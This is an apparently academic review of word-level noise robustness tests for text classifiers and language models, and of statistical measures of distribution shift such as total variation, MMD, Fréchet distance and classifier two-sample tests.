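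Moradi and Samwald's sentiment scores are harder to use because it is unclear which version of the dataset they come from. Moradi and Samwald describe five classes, from very negative to very positive, and give training and test set sizes that fit the five-class version. But their accuracies on clean text run from 87.6% to 94.0%, which is typical of the two-class version. The much simpler models that Desai and colleagues tested scored 86.7% and 89.5% on two classes.

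A given drop in accuracy is more serious when there are fewer classes, because random guessing is then more accurate. BERT's accuracy on the sentiment data fell from 92.2% to 67.5% under synonym replacement. This drop is 34% of BERT's original advantage over random guessing if the data has five balanced classes, and 59% if it has two.

BERT's reported accuracy of 73.7% after deletion is also puzzling, because accuracy on exactly 200 texts has to be a multiple of half a point. The TREC scores have the same problem if each question gets one prediction, since micro-F1 then equals accuracy. It is safer to leave the sentiment scores out of comparisons between studies and to ignore differences of a point or two in the TREC scores.

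### Word noise in the studies of 2026

More recent studies use larger models, though mostly small open ones rather than the leading commercial systems. Many of their tasks aren't classification, which matters because a topic classifier can often do without a particular word, while a model solving a maths problem may not be able to.

Yadav and colleagues report the area under the relative-drop curve of LLaDA and LLaMA-3 for each type of word noise on GSM8K and TriviaQA. In TriviaQA, the model has to answer trivia questions in its own words.

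| Word noise | TriviaQA, LLaDA | TriviaQA, LLaMA-3 | GSM8K, LLaDA | GSM8K, LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of content words | 0.196 | 0.259 | 0.560 | 0.766 |
| Synonym replacement | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.280 |
| Local shuffling | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.291 |
| Repeated words | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.106 | 0.201 |

These numbers can't be areas as the paper defines them, because the highest noise rate is 0.3 and a relative drop can't exceed 1, so the area can't exceed 0.3. The researchers probably divided each area by the range of noise rates, which would make it an average relative drop. A rough check supports this. Averaging the published areas for all nine noise types on TriviaQA, weighted by the number of rates for each, gives 0.35 for LLaDA and 0.44 for LLaMA-3, close to the average relative drops of 0.32 and 0.41 that the paper reports separately.

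On that reading, LLaMA-3 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on trivia and three-quarters on maths when content words were deleted. Some of this loss is weak evidence about robustness, because deletion can remove information needed for the answer. In the paper's example, a question about France's capital becomes "What is the of France?", which nobody could answer with confidence. The same is true of a maths problem that has lost the word "half". Repeating words removes no information, so LLaMA-3's loss of about 20% on maths from repetition is more clearly a weakness of the model.

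In Yadav and colleagues' results, word-level noise hurts the diffusion model LLaDA less than LLaMA-3 in all eight comparisons in the table. This is evidence against their comment that such noise is disproportionately damaging to diffusion models. Their conclusion that diffusion models are not robust by design is better supported. Across all types of noise, LLaDA beat LLaMA-3 in 88% of the conditions on ARC, but Dream, another diffusion model, beat Qwen in only 47%.

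They also checked how much corrupting the entire prompt mattered. In a smaller test, they corrupted only the question and left the instructions and answer options intact, using two kinds of character noise and word deletion at a rate of 0.2. The relative drop on ARC was 10% for LLaDA, 18% for LLaMA-3 and about 5% for Dream and Qwen. These drops are between a quarter and a half of the averages over all 32 conditions. The two sets of conditions differ, but these three types of noise are not especially mild, so damage to the instructions or options probably caused much of the original loss.

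That explanation doesn't apply to maths. On GSM8K, LLaDA still lost 49% of its accuracy and LLaMA-3 lost 53% when only the question was corrupted. Those problems have no answer options to corrupt, and the question makes up most of the prompt.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, avoid the difficulty by corrupting only the questions and leaving the answer options clean. They test twelve open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, and alter 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question by mistyping, doubling or removing a letter in each one. At the 10% level, a tenth of the words contain a spelling error, which is quite different from a tenth of the words being missing.

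#### Models with compressed parameters

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether quantization makes models more sensitive to noise. Quantization saves memory by storing each of a model's parameters with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16. The paper uses 15 types of noise, six of them at word level: inserting, deleting, swapping, repeating and translating words, and adding slang such as "lol".

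The noise level was a number of words, 4 or 16, capped at the length of the prompt. If the prompt were only the six-word question "What is the capital of France?", a level of 4 would alter two-thirds of it and a level of 16 would alter all of it. The operations are milder than those proportions suggest, because deletion removes only filler words and most insertions leave the question answerable.

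On noisy TriviaQA questions, the 4-bit versions of LLaMA-3-8B stayed close to the full-precision model in accuracy. Accuracy rose with the total number of bits in the model, on both noisy and clean questions. For the same total number of bits, a larger model at 4-bit precision generally did better than a smaller one at higher precision. The main results therefore give no sign that moderate compression makes a model more fragile. However, the averages behind this trend include nine types of character noise, and the task is open question answering rather than classification.

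#### Noise and next-word prediction

*How Perturbations Propagate* is even further from classification, because it measures how well four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in encyclopedia text. The score is the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual token. A rise of 1 means this probability has typically fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The smallest GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.92 on clean text.

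| Noise | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffling within one window | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |
| Random word replacement | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Random token replacement | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |

At the 30% level, random words raised the loss by 3.46 and synonyms raised it by 1.51. The program may not have found a synonym for every word it selected, so the synonym test may have changed fewer words. A rise in loss also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in accuracy. The loss appears to cover all the corrupted text, including the random words, which even a perfect model couldn't predict. A classifier could still recognise a passage's topic even if many of its words were hard to predict.

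The difference between absolute and relative scores also matters when comparing model families. With 5% of tokens replaced at random, the GPT-2 models had an average loss 0.438 higher than the Qwen models. But their loss was already 0.592 higher on clean text, so the noise raised GPT-2's loss by 0.154 less than Qwen's. Shuffling at the 30% level instead raised GPT-2's loss by about 0.3 more than Qwen's. The two families also split text into tokens differently, which makes even these adjusted figures hard to compare.

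### Random and targeted word choice

All these results come from altering randomly chosen words. Desai and colleagues repeated their comparison of random deletion and deletion guided by LIME's ranking on four classification datasets, deleting up to eight words. The table shows the accuracy of their bidirectional LSTM.

| Dataset | Average length | Clean | 8 random words deleted | 8 top-ranked words deleted |
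|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 18 words | 89.5% | 76.2% | 70.0% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 51 words | 99.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 139 words | 96.6% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 233 words | 90.1% | 88.0% | 80.8% |

Eight words are about 3% of an average IMDB review. Deleting eight words at random lowered accuracy by 2 points, and deleting the eight top-ranked words lowered it by 9. The paper calls the difference between the two strategies minor outside SST2, but for this model it is between 6 and 9 points on all four datasets. With three deletions on SST2, the difference was 11.8 points.

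With FastText, the simpler classifier, by contrast, accuracy under the two strategies never differed by more than 0.1 points on IMDB. On DBpedia, accuracy was slightly lower after deleting eight random words (89.2%) than after deleting the top-ranked eight (90.1%). Targeted deletion therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy more than random deletion, at least when LIME ranks the words.

The set of texts also changed with the number of deletions, so the points on each curve don't come from the same test set. The researchers left a text out of the eight-word test if LIME's list had fewer than eight eligible words for it. This keeps the comparison between random and targeted deletion fair, but it presumably removed short texts as the number of deletions rose.

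This might explain one of their odder results, that the LSTM's accuracy on SST2 rose by 4.8% as they replaced more words with synonyms. They suggest that the substitutes expressed the sentiment more clearly, which is possible. But if they skipped short texts here too, the remaining reviews may have been easier.

Marjanović and colleagues compared altering words at random with altering words ranked by importance in two ways. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT on three classification tasks, covering sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in tweets, and hate speech. Altering the words that human annotators had marked as important did the most damage at all but very high noise levels. Altering the words to which the model was most sensitive, according to its gradients, did more damage than random choice at α = 0.05, but this effect was weaker at α = 0.1, and overall the method did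 about as much damage as random choice.

People identified the vital words better than the model's own gradients did, perhaps because a gradient estimates the effect of a slight change to a word's vector. Masking or misspelling the word changes the input much more, so the estimate may not hold.

Accuracy also depended on the type of noise. Of the seven types, replacing words with a mask symbol was generally the most harmful. Typos that hit a neighbouring key were among the least harmful, and so were synonyms, perhaps partly because of the ceiling on replacements.

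A tester can also keep the positions fixed and look for harmful replacements. *How Perturbations Propagate* does this with a version of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find them. At each randomly chosen position, the program shortlists 50 tokens, tries them, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A control test puts random tokens in the same positions.

When at most 5% of tokens could be changed, random tokens raised the smallest GPT-2 model's loss from 3.92 to 4.81, and chosen tokens raised it to 5.38. At a limit of 30%, the loss was 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with chosen ones. Chosen tokens raised the loss more than random ones in all six models at both limits. The loss also depends on how many tokens the program shortlists. At 30%, a shortlist of one token gave a loss of 8.91, barely worse than random, while a shortlist of 100 gave 11.65. The harm therefore isn't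 determined by α, even in combination with the edited positions.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Errors are less dangerous if the model becomes unsure when it is likely to be wrong, because a company can send doubtful cases to a person. Marjanović and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty as well as accuracy. One of their measures is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

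H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06, and one of 75% to 25% has an entropy of 0.56. For the other measure, they ran the model repeatedly while switching off some of its units at random, then took the entropy of the resulting predictions. This is meant to capture uncertainty in the model's parameters.

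Uncertainty often rose with noise, but more slowly than accuracy fell. This mismatch was especially large for RoBERTa. When the researchers replaced letters with digits and symbols, so that "artful" became "@r7ful", BERT's accuracy on film reviews dropped steeply while neither measure of uncertainty rose much. A system that sends only low-confidence texts to human review would miss many of those errors.

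Yadav and colleagues found the same problem in diffusion language models. On clean ARC questions, LLaDA's average confidence rounded to 100.0%, but its accuracy was 86%. LLaMA-3, an ordinary autoregressive model, had an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 84%. When the researchers swapped letters at a rate of 0.3, the diffusion models' accuracy collapsed, but their confidence stayed at 93% or more. The autoregressive models became less confident as they became less accurate.

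An overconfident model's confidence scores can still help identify its mistakes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On clean ARC questions, LLaDA scored 0.772 and LLaMA-3 scored 0.520. LLaDA was consistently overconfident, but sorting its answers by confidence would have helped find the mistakes, while sorting LLaMA-3's would have been almost useless.

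Ayadi and colleagues use an entropy-based version of this score to conclude that quantization makes language models more robust to natural noise. Several 4-bit versions of LLaMA-3-8B were better than the original at giving their wrong answers lower certainty, but they only matched its accuracy. Larger models tended to answer more noisy questions correctly but had lower AUROC on them. A model can therefore become more robust by one of these measures and less robust by the other.

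## What distribution shift is and how it is measured in text

The results so far show how accurately models classify text after a given amount of editing. Restating them in terms of distribution shift requires a definition of shift and a way to estimate its size from text collections.

### Changes in the texts, the class frequencies and the labelling

Let P(x, y) be the probability that the training distribution D produces the text x with the label y, and let Q(x, y) be the same probability for D′, the distribution behind the data that the model now has to classify. There is a shift whenever P and Q differ. Either distribution can be split into factors in two ways:

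P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is how often a text occurs, P(y) is how often a class occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label once the text is known. Three kinds of shift have names of their own:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Reviewers start typing on their phones, so reviews get shorter and contain more slang, but any given review still deserves the label it would have had before.
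- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. A bad year for films raises the share of negative reviews from 50% to 70%, though negative reviews read much as they always did.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. A website decides to count three-star reviews as negative, so the same text now gets a different label.

In an ordinary noise test, word noise changes the texts but not the class frequencies, because the tester keeps every label. It can also change the relation between text and label. When an edit reverses a review's meaning and the tester keeps the old label, the test set pairs the text with a label it would almost never have had in training. A noise test with outdated labels is therefore partly a test of concept shift, which no classifier could pass.

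Relabelling the corrupted texts removes that problem but can change the class frequencies. For example, correctly relabelling the shuffled sentences in Pham and colleagues' grammar task would have left almost no sentences in the "acceptable" class.

The distances below compare texts and ignore labels. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such measures, assumes covariate shift because nobody has labelled the new data yet. A text distance cannot detect concept shift. It would stay at zero if the website changed its rule for three-star reviews, however many predictions became wrong.

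### Total variation

Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities that two distributions give to the text x. The total variation between them is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of texts. If 30% of clean reviews and 75% of corrupted ones contain a word missing from the dictionary, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.45.

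A model's accuracy can't change by more than the total variation between P(x, y) and Q(x, y), because the cases it gets right form a set of text–label pairs. Under pure covariate shift, this distance equals the total variation between the text distributions, P(x) and Q(x). Under concept shift it can be larger, so the distance between the text distributions no longer bounds the change in accuracy.

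Total variation is almost impossible to estimate for whole texts. Two samples of 1,000 long reviews will probably have no review in common, so a direct calculation gives 1 even if both samples come from the same source. Total variation also ignores how similar two texts are. Adding a stray comma to every review can move the distribution as far from the original as replacing the reviews with tax forms. Researchers therefore either apply total variation to something simpler, such as word frequencies, or use a different distance.

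### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does take similarity into account. It needs a representation of each text, usually an embedding vector, and a kernel k, which is a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. With x and x′ drawn independently from p, and z and z′ from q,

MMD²(p, q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(x, z)

where E is the average. In words, MMD compares the similarity of texts within each set with the similarity of texts across the two sets. If the average similarity is 0.50 among clean reviews, 0.46 among corrupted ones and 0.44 between a clean and a corrupted one, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.46 − 0.88 = 0.08.

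Its main weakness is its dependence on the kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)

The tester has to choose σ, which sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. At σ = 0.05, the setting Kashyap and colleagues used, two vectors a distance of 1 apart have a similarity of e⁻²⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If most embeddings are at least that far apart, a lightly edited review and an unrelated one will both have almost no similarity to the original. A very large σ makes every pair of texts look alike.

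Setting k(x, z) = −‖x − z‖ removes the need to choose σ and turns MMD² into the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the sets minus the average distance within each set. *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (Ackerman, Kour and Farchi, 2023) uses a version based on cosine distance as its model example of a measure that reflects both distributions in full.

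### Fréchet distance between embeddings

The Fréchet distance summarises each set of embeddings by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary and how they vary together. It then computes

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For embeddings with a single coordinate, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. The measure came to text from research on generated images, and Lee and Ha (2023), in *Unsupervised Text Embedding Space Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks for Text Synthesis*, use a version called Fréchet BERT Distance to judge machine-written sentences.

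Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero even if one forms a single cluster and the other forms several. The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate, because it has about 295,000 distinct entries for the 768-number embeddings that the standard BERT model produces. Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, add that the distance does not show what kind of difference there is between the sets.

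### A classifier that tells the two sets apart

Another approach is to train a second classifier, separate from the one under test, to guess which set a text came from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps:

1. Label every text in the first set 0 and every text in the second set 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the texts and divide them into a training part and a test part.
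3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.

If n is the number of texts in the test part, lᵢ the true set of text i and f(zᵢ) the classifier's guess, the statistic is

t = (1/n) Σ 1[f(zᵢ) = lᵢ]

where 1[·] is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference. The best possible classifier would score (1 + TV)/2, so 2t − 1 estimates the total variation from below. An accuracy of 75% is evidence that the total variation is at least 0.5, give or take chance variation. Kashyap and colleagues define the "proxy A-distance" as 1 − 2ε, where ε is the classifier's error rate, which is the same quantity.

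A weak classifier can miss a large shift. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that the power of classifier-based tests (their chance of detecting a real difference) depends heavily on the classifier. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to paraphrase a set of texts, then trained two classifiers to separate the paraphrases from the originals. A classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC (the AUROC of the previous section) of 76.2%, and a small GPT-2-type network reached 99.0%, where 50% is chance. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that an accuracy-based test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel, so choosing a classifier is in effect choosing a kernel.

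The method also has a ceiling, because once the classifier separates the sets perfectly, adding more noise can't raise its accuracy.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log m(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where m is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 50 tokens. For the smallest GPT-2 model in *How Perturbations Propagate*, the loss on clean text corresponds to a perplexity of about 50, and replacing 5% of the words with synonyms raised that to about 67.

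Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, describe perplexity as a standard proxy for how familiar a text is to a large language model. It is not a distance between distributions, however. Leaving aside the division by length, the average loss on texts from q is

H(q) + KL(q ‖ m)

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the texts are. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q(x) log(q(x)/m(x)), measures how badly the model m describes them. Perplexity depends on both, so a test set that repeats one common sentence a thousand times, and therefore has zero entropy, could have a very low perplexity even though it looks nothing like ordinary reviews.

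One remedy, which Kashyap and colleagues trace to research on choosing training data for machine translation, is to score each text with two language models, one trained on each source, and subtract one score from the other so that the entropy cancels. A tester would also need to train the first language model on the classifier's training texts, because a general-purpose model measures how unusual the reviews are compared with everything it was trained on, rather than with those texts.

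### What two clean samples look like

None of these numbers means much alone, because even two samples from the same distribution rarely give a distance of exactly zero. The first term of the Fréchet distance shows why. If each sample contains n independent texts, the squared gap between the two sample means is on average

2 Tr(Σ) / n

With 100 texts per sample, that is ten times as large as with 1,000. A tester who compared 100 corrupted texts with 100 clean ones could report a sizeable distance that had nothing to do with the noise. The usual remedy is to measure a baseline:

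1. Split the clean texts at random into two sets of equal size, A and B.
2. Compute the distance from A to B.
3. Corrupt B and compute the distance from A to the corrupted copy.
4. Repeat with new random splits to see how much both distances vary.

Kour and colleagues compute a baseline like this by averaging the distance between random samples of one corpus. The baseline for classifier accuracy can be derived from theory. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), accuracy on two samples from the same distribution approximately follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test texts. The standard deviation is therefore 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 test texts and 3.5 points for 200. An accuracy of 53% would be mild evidence of a shift with 1,000 test texts, but no evidence with 200.

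The formula assumes that the texts are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Zhao and colleagues collected one blogger's posts, shuffled them, and split them at random into sets. They then cut each post into sequences and trained a classifier to tell two of the sets apart. AUC should have been close to 50%, but it was 52.0% with five sequences per post and 58.6% with 25. They attribute this to each post having its own topic and vocabulary, so a classifier that has learned the words of a post can recognise other passages from it. Anyone who tests on passages from a few long documents should therefore expect a baseline above 50% and measure it.

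The measured distance also depends on whether the corrupted texts are copies of the clean texts they are compared with. Comparing B with its own corrupted copy gives a distance of exactly zero with no noise (α = 0). With light noise, the distance may still be smaller than that between two clean samples, because each corrupted text remains close to its original.

### Corrupting a share of the documents

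In the simplest kind of noise, a share α of the documents comes from a corrupted distribution r, and the rest come from the clean distribution p. The mixture is

q(x) = (1 − α) p(x) + α r(x)

Subtracting it from p leaves

p(x) − q(x) = α (p(x) − r(x))

and inserting this into the definition of total variation gives

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ α |p(x) − r(x)| = α TV(p, r)

The total variation distance therefore rises linearly with α. The slope is TV(p, r), the distance between clean and fully corrupted documents, and it depends on how the words are changed. Suppose TV(p, r) is 0.9 for shuffling all the words and 0.3 for replacing a single adjective. Corrupting 20% of the documents then moves the test set by 0.18 with shuffling and 0.06 with replacement, although a plot would label both α = 0.2.

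When α is a share of documents, expected accuracy also changes linearly with α. For one operation, the drop in accuracy is therefore proportional to the total variation, and α measures distance up to an unknown constant. That constant can differ between operations, so α cannot be used to compare them.

MMD is also proportional to α, since MMD(p, q) = α MMD(p, r). Many programs instead report MMD², which is proportional to α². At α = 0.1, MMD is at 10% of its value at α = 1, but MMD² is at only 1%, so a plot of MMD² looks flat at low noise levels.

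### Corrupting a share of the words

Most noise tests spread their edits over every document. Take texts of l words, and let the program alter each word independently with probability α. No word changes with probability (1 − α)^l, and this is the same for every text of that length. The corrupted distribution is therefore also a mixture:

q(x) = (1 − α)^l p(x) + (1 − (1 − α)^l) r(x)

where r is now the distribution of texts in which the program altered at least one word. The formula for corrupted documents applies again, with 1 − (1 − α)^l as the share:

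TV(p, q) = (1 − (1 − α)^l) TV(p, r) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^l

The last step uses the fact that total variation never exceeds 1. The table shows the resulting upper bound.

| Noise level α | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.99996 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | almost exactly 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | almost exactly 1 |

The same α permits very different distances, depending on the length of the texts and how the altered words are spread among them. If a program alters a tenth of all words in 1,000 twenty-word reviews and confines the changes to 100 reviews, the total variation is at most 0.1. If it alters each word independently with probability 0.1, the total variation can be as high as 0.88.

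How close the true distance comes to the bound depends on the operation. Replacing words with a mask symbol that never occurs in clean text reaches the bound exactly, because every altered text then has probability zero under p. If texts were strings of words drawn independently from a frequency list, and the noise replaced words with fresh draws from the same list, the corrupted texts would have the same distribution as the clean ones, and the total variation would be zero at every noise level. Real replacements fall between these two cases.

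For long texts, total variation stops being informative well before the noise becomes severe. Masking 5% of the words in a 200-word review puts the distance at practically 1, so masking 50% can't increase it much, even though a reader would find that far more damaging. The bound is also uninformative for operations that always make at least one edit, such as Wei and Zou's synonym replacement on a text with eligible words, because the share of unchanged texts is then zero.

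### How the choice of representation changes the answer

Total variation between representations is never larger than total variation between the texts, because simplifying a text can only discard differences. How much is discarded depends on how the text is simplified.

Random swap is the clearest case, because it never changes a text's word counts. Any distance based on word counts therefore stays at zero however many swaps the program makes, even if it scrambles every review in the test set. A distance based on pairs of neighbouring words would rise with the first swap.

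The table shows that word frequencies give odd results for other operations too. The middle column gives the total variation between the word frequencies of the original film review and those of an edited copy. The last column gives the average effect on the pooled words of a large collection.

| Three edits to the review | One review | Large collection |
|---|---|---|
| Replace three words with new ones | 3/13 = 0.23 | Above zero |
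| Insert three new words | 3/16 = 0.19 | Above zero |
| Delete three words | 3/13 = 0.23 | Zero if every word is equally likely to go |
| Swap three times | 0 | 0 |

Random deletion clearly changes a single review but not the relative word frequencies of the pooled reviews. If a program deletes a fifth of all words at random, it removes about a fifth of the occurrences of both "comedy" and "the", so each makes up the same share of what remains. The distance is therefore zero on average, even though the texts have lost a fifth of their words. Tag-matched replacement also preserves the pooled frequencies on average, by design. A program that protects stop words changes them, because it makes "the" relatively more common.

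Embeddings retain some information about word order and grammar, but how much depends on the model that produces them. The embeddings of the classifier under test contain the information its predictions rest on, but using them to measure shift is circular in the same way as Wei and Zou's plot of edited sentences. If the classifier ignores "not", the measured distance will be close to zero for edits that add or remove the word, which are the edits its developers should worry about. An independent model's embeddings avoid this circularity but may reflect changes that make no difference to the classifier.

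### Checking the distances on mixtures of known composition

Kour and colleagues tested which distances can be trusted by building collections whose differences they knew in advance. They mixed two sources, such as general requests to a digital assistant and questions to a bank, in steps from all of the first to all of the second. A good distance should correctly rank pairs of mixtures by how different they are. For instance, it should be smaller between mixtures with 20% and 30% bank questions than between mixtures with 10% and 40%.

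Such mixtures are suitable here because the total variation between two of them equals the difference in their shares times the total variation between the sources. The table shows how often each of four distances ranks a pair of comparisons correctly, using twelve mixtures of 100 texts each. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Distance | Assistant requests and bank questions | Flight bookings and Yahoo questions |
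|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (chi-squared) | 85% | 94% |
| Fréchet | 81% | 90% |
| Classifier accuracy | 70% | 83% |
| MAUVE | 89% | 98% |

MAUVE groups embeddings into clusters and compares how the two sets are spread over them. It did best, but plain word frequencies came second on both pairs of sources. The classifier's poor result may be largely due to the small samples, since it was trained on only part of 200 texts. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* lists this as a drawback of the method, along with low power.

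Kour and colleagues found that most of the distance measures needed around 1,000 texts to come close to their long-run values. When the two samples differed in size, classifier accuracy and MAUVE were too low and the Fréchet distance was too high. A tester who compares a large training set with a small corrupted test set could therefore find a larger or smaller shift depending only on the measure used.

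In another experiment, they repeatedly trained a text generator on bank questions and compared its output with the real questions after each round. The output came closer to the real questions in meaning, but a distance based on how steeply word frequencies decline from common to rare words increased, so two reasonable measures of distance gave opposite results.

These experiments mix whole documents without changing the words inside them, so they are good evidence about noise that affects a share of the documents but weaker evidence about a few word edits in every document.

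### Moving points by a controlled amount

Ackerman and colleagues came closer to that second situation with artificial data. They generated 300 points in three clusters, made a slightly jittered copy, and moved a group of neighbouring points in the copy away from their cluster. In one series they moved 10% of the points by increasing distances, and in the other they moved a growing share of the points by a fixed distance. They repeated each setting 20 times.

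As Ackerman and colleagues moved the 10% of points further out, a measure based on each point's nearest neighbour rose fairly steadily from the start. The Fréchet distance barely changed at first and climbed later. They consider this an advantage, since a measure of whole distributions shouldn't react strongly to a small local change. The formula may partly explain the slow start, because moving a tenth of the points by δ moves the overall mean by 0.1δ, and the usual form of the Fréchet distance squares that shift. In a noise test, a flat stretch at low α could therefore reflect the formula as much as the texts.

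They also tested pairs of Quora questions that people had marked as having the same meaning, putting the first question of each pair in one set and the second in the other. The two sets had no question in common, so total variation computed on whole questions would be 1, but most embedding-based distances between them were small. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4's paraphrases also kept much of the original meaning, yet a trained classifier identified them almost perfectly, partly because GPT-4 often used words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". Whether a synonym-replaced test set counts as near or far therefore depends on whether the distance is meant to reflect differences in meaning or how easily a classifier can tell the texts apart.

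Kashyap and colleagues judged distance measures by whether a larger distance goes with a larger loss of performance when a model moves to another dataset. For sentiment, the correlation was 0.71 for Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies, 0.54 for the proxy A-distance, between 0.52 and 0.62 for MMD depending on the kernel, and about zero for cosine distance. Five datasets yield only 20 ordered pairs, so the 95% interval around 0.71 would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 even if the pairs were independent. The ranking of the first three measures is therefore uncertain, but cosine distance looks like a poor choice.

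### Detecting texts with words removed

The experiment closest to a word-noise test comes from research on explaining predictions, where methods such as LIME delete words from a text and measure how the prediction changes. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) suspected that the shortened texts were so unlike normal writing that a model's predictions on them revealed little.

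They took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and made two shortened versions of each, one without a randomly chosen sentence and one without the same number of randomly chosen words. They then compared BERT's embeddings of the originals and the shortened versions by the Wasserstein distance:

W₁(p, q) = min E‖x − z‖

The minimum is over all ways of pairing texts from p with texts from q, so W₁ is the smallest average distance the vectors would have to move to turn one set into the other. Both deletions removed the same number of words, but W₁ was 8.6 after removing scattered words and 4.1 after removing a sentence.

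Rychener and colleagues then tested whether lighter editing was also detectable. They removed only five words or one sentence, and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to distinguish the embeddings of the shortened texts from those of the originals. They used four language models and text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit and the New York Times. In every combination of model and text source, the classifier was much better at detecting the missing words than the missing sentence. For most of the models, its accuracy on missing sentences was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but with RoBERTa's embeddings it could still detect them.

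The Wikipedia passages in this second experiment averaged 138 words and five sentences, so deleting five words removed under 4% of an average passage and deleting one sentence removed about a fifth. The smaller edit produced the larger measured shift, presumably because scattered deletions break the grammar, while a passage missing one sentence is still made of normal sentences.

Rychener and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that texts with a sentence removed stay within the normal distribution and should get normal accuracy. They report no Wasserstein distance between two separate sets of unedited passages, so it is hard to tell whether 4.1 is large or small. The random forest failed on one model's embeddings, but a stronger classifier might succeed. The removed sentence may also have contained the reviewer's verdict, so the text could look normal but no longer show which label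 is correct.

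## Whether the noise level tracks distribution shift

A tester who reads the horizontal axis of a robustness curve as distance from the training data relies on four premises:

1. More edits move the texts further from their originals.
2. The distance of the corrupted texts from the clean test texts is also their distance from the training distribution.
3. Equal noise levels produce equal shifts, whatever the operation, dataset and model.
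4. A greater shift lowers accuracy more.

Some uses of the curve require only some of the four premises. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to claim that deletion at α = 0.3 moves texts further from the training data than deletion at α = 0.1. Comparing deletion with synonym replacement at the same α also requires premise 3, and attributing a fall in accuracy to the shift requires premise 4.

### More edits and more distance

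More edits usually move a text further from its original. With nested deletions, the Levenshtein distance from the original rises at every step. Distances between collections of texts tend to rise as well. *SOL* represents each text by the vectors that a language model computes for all of its tokens, and compares two collections with a form of the Wasserstein distance. This distance grew as the researchers shuffled more of the text, and as they inserted more copies of one fixed token.

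Random swap is an exception because a later swap can undo an earlier one. If every text in a corpus has two words, one swap per text reverses the word order in all of them, turning "disjointed parody" into "parody disjointed", but two swaps per text leave the corpus unchanged.

The problem shrinks as texts get longer. If a text has l different words, the expected share of words out of their original position after n swaps is

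(1 − 1/l) (1 − (1 − 2/(l − 1))ⁿ)

| Swaps | 2 words | 3 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 67% | 19% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| 20 | 0% | 67% | 85% |

In a three-word text, swaps after the first don't change the average number of words out of place. After two swaps, the text is back in its original order a third of the time, and all three words are out of place the rest of the time.

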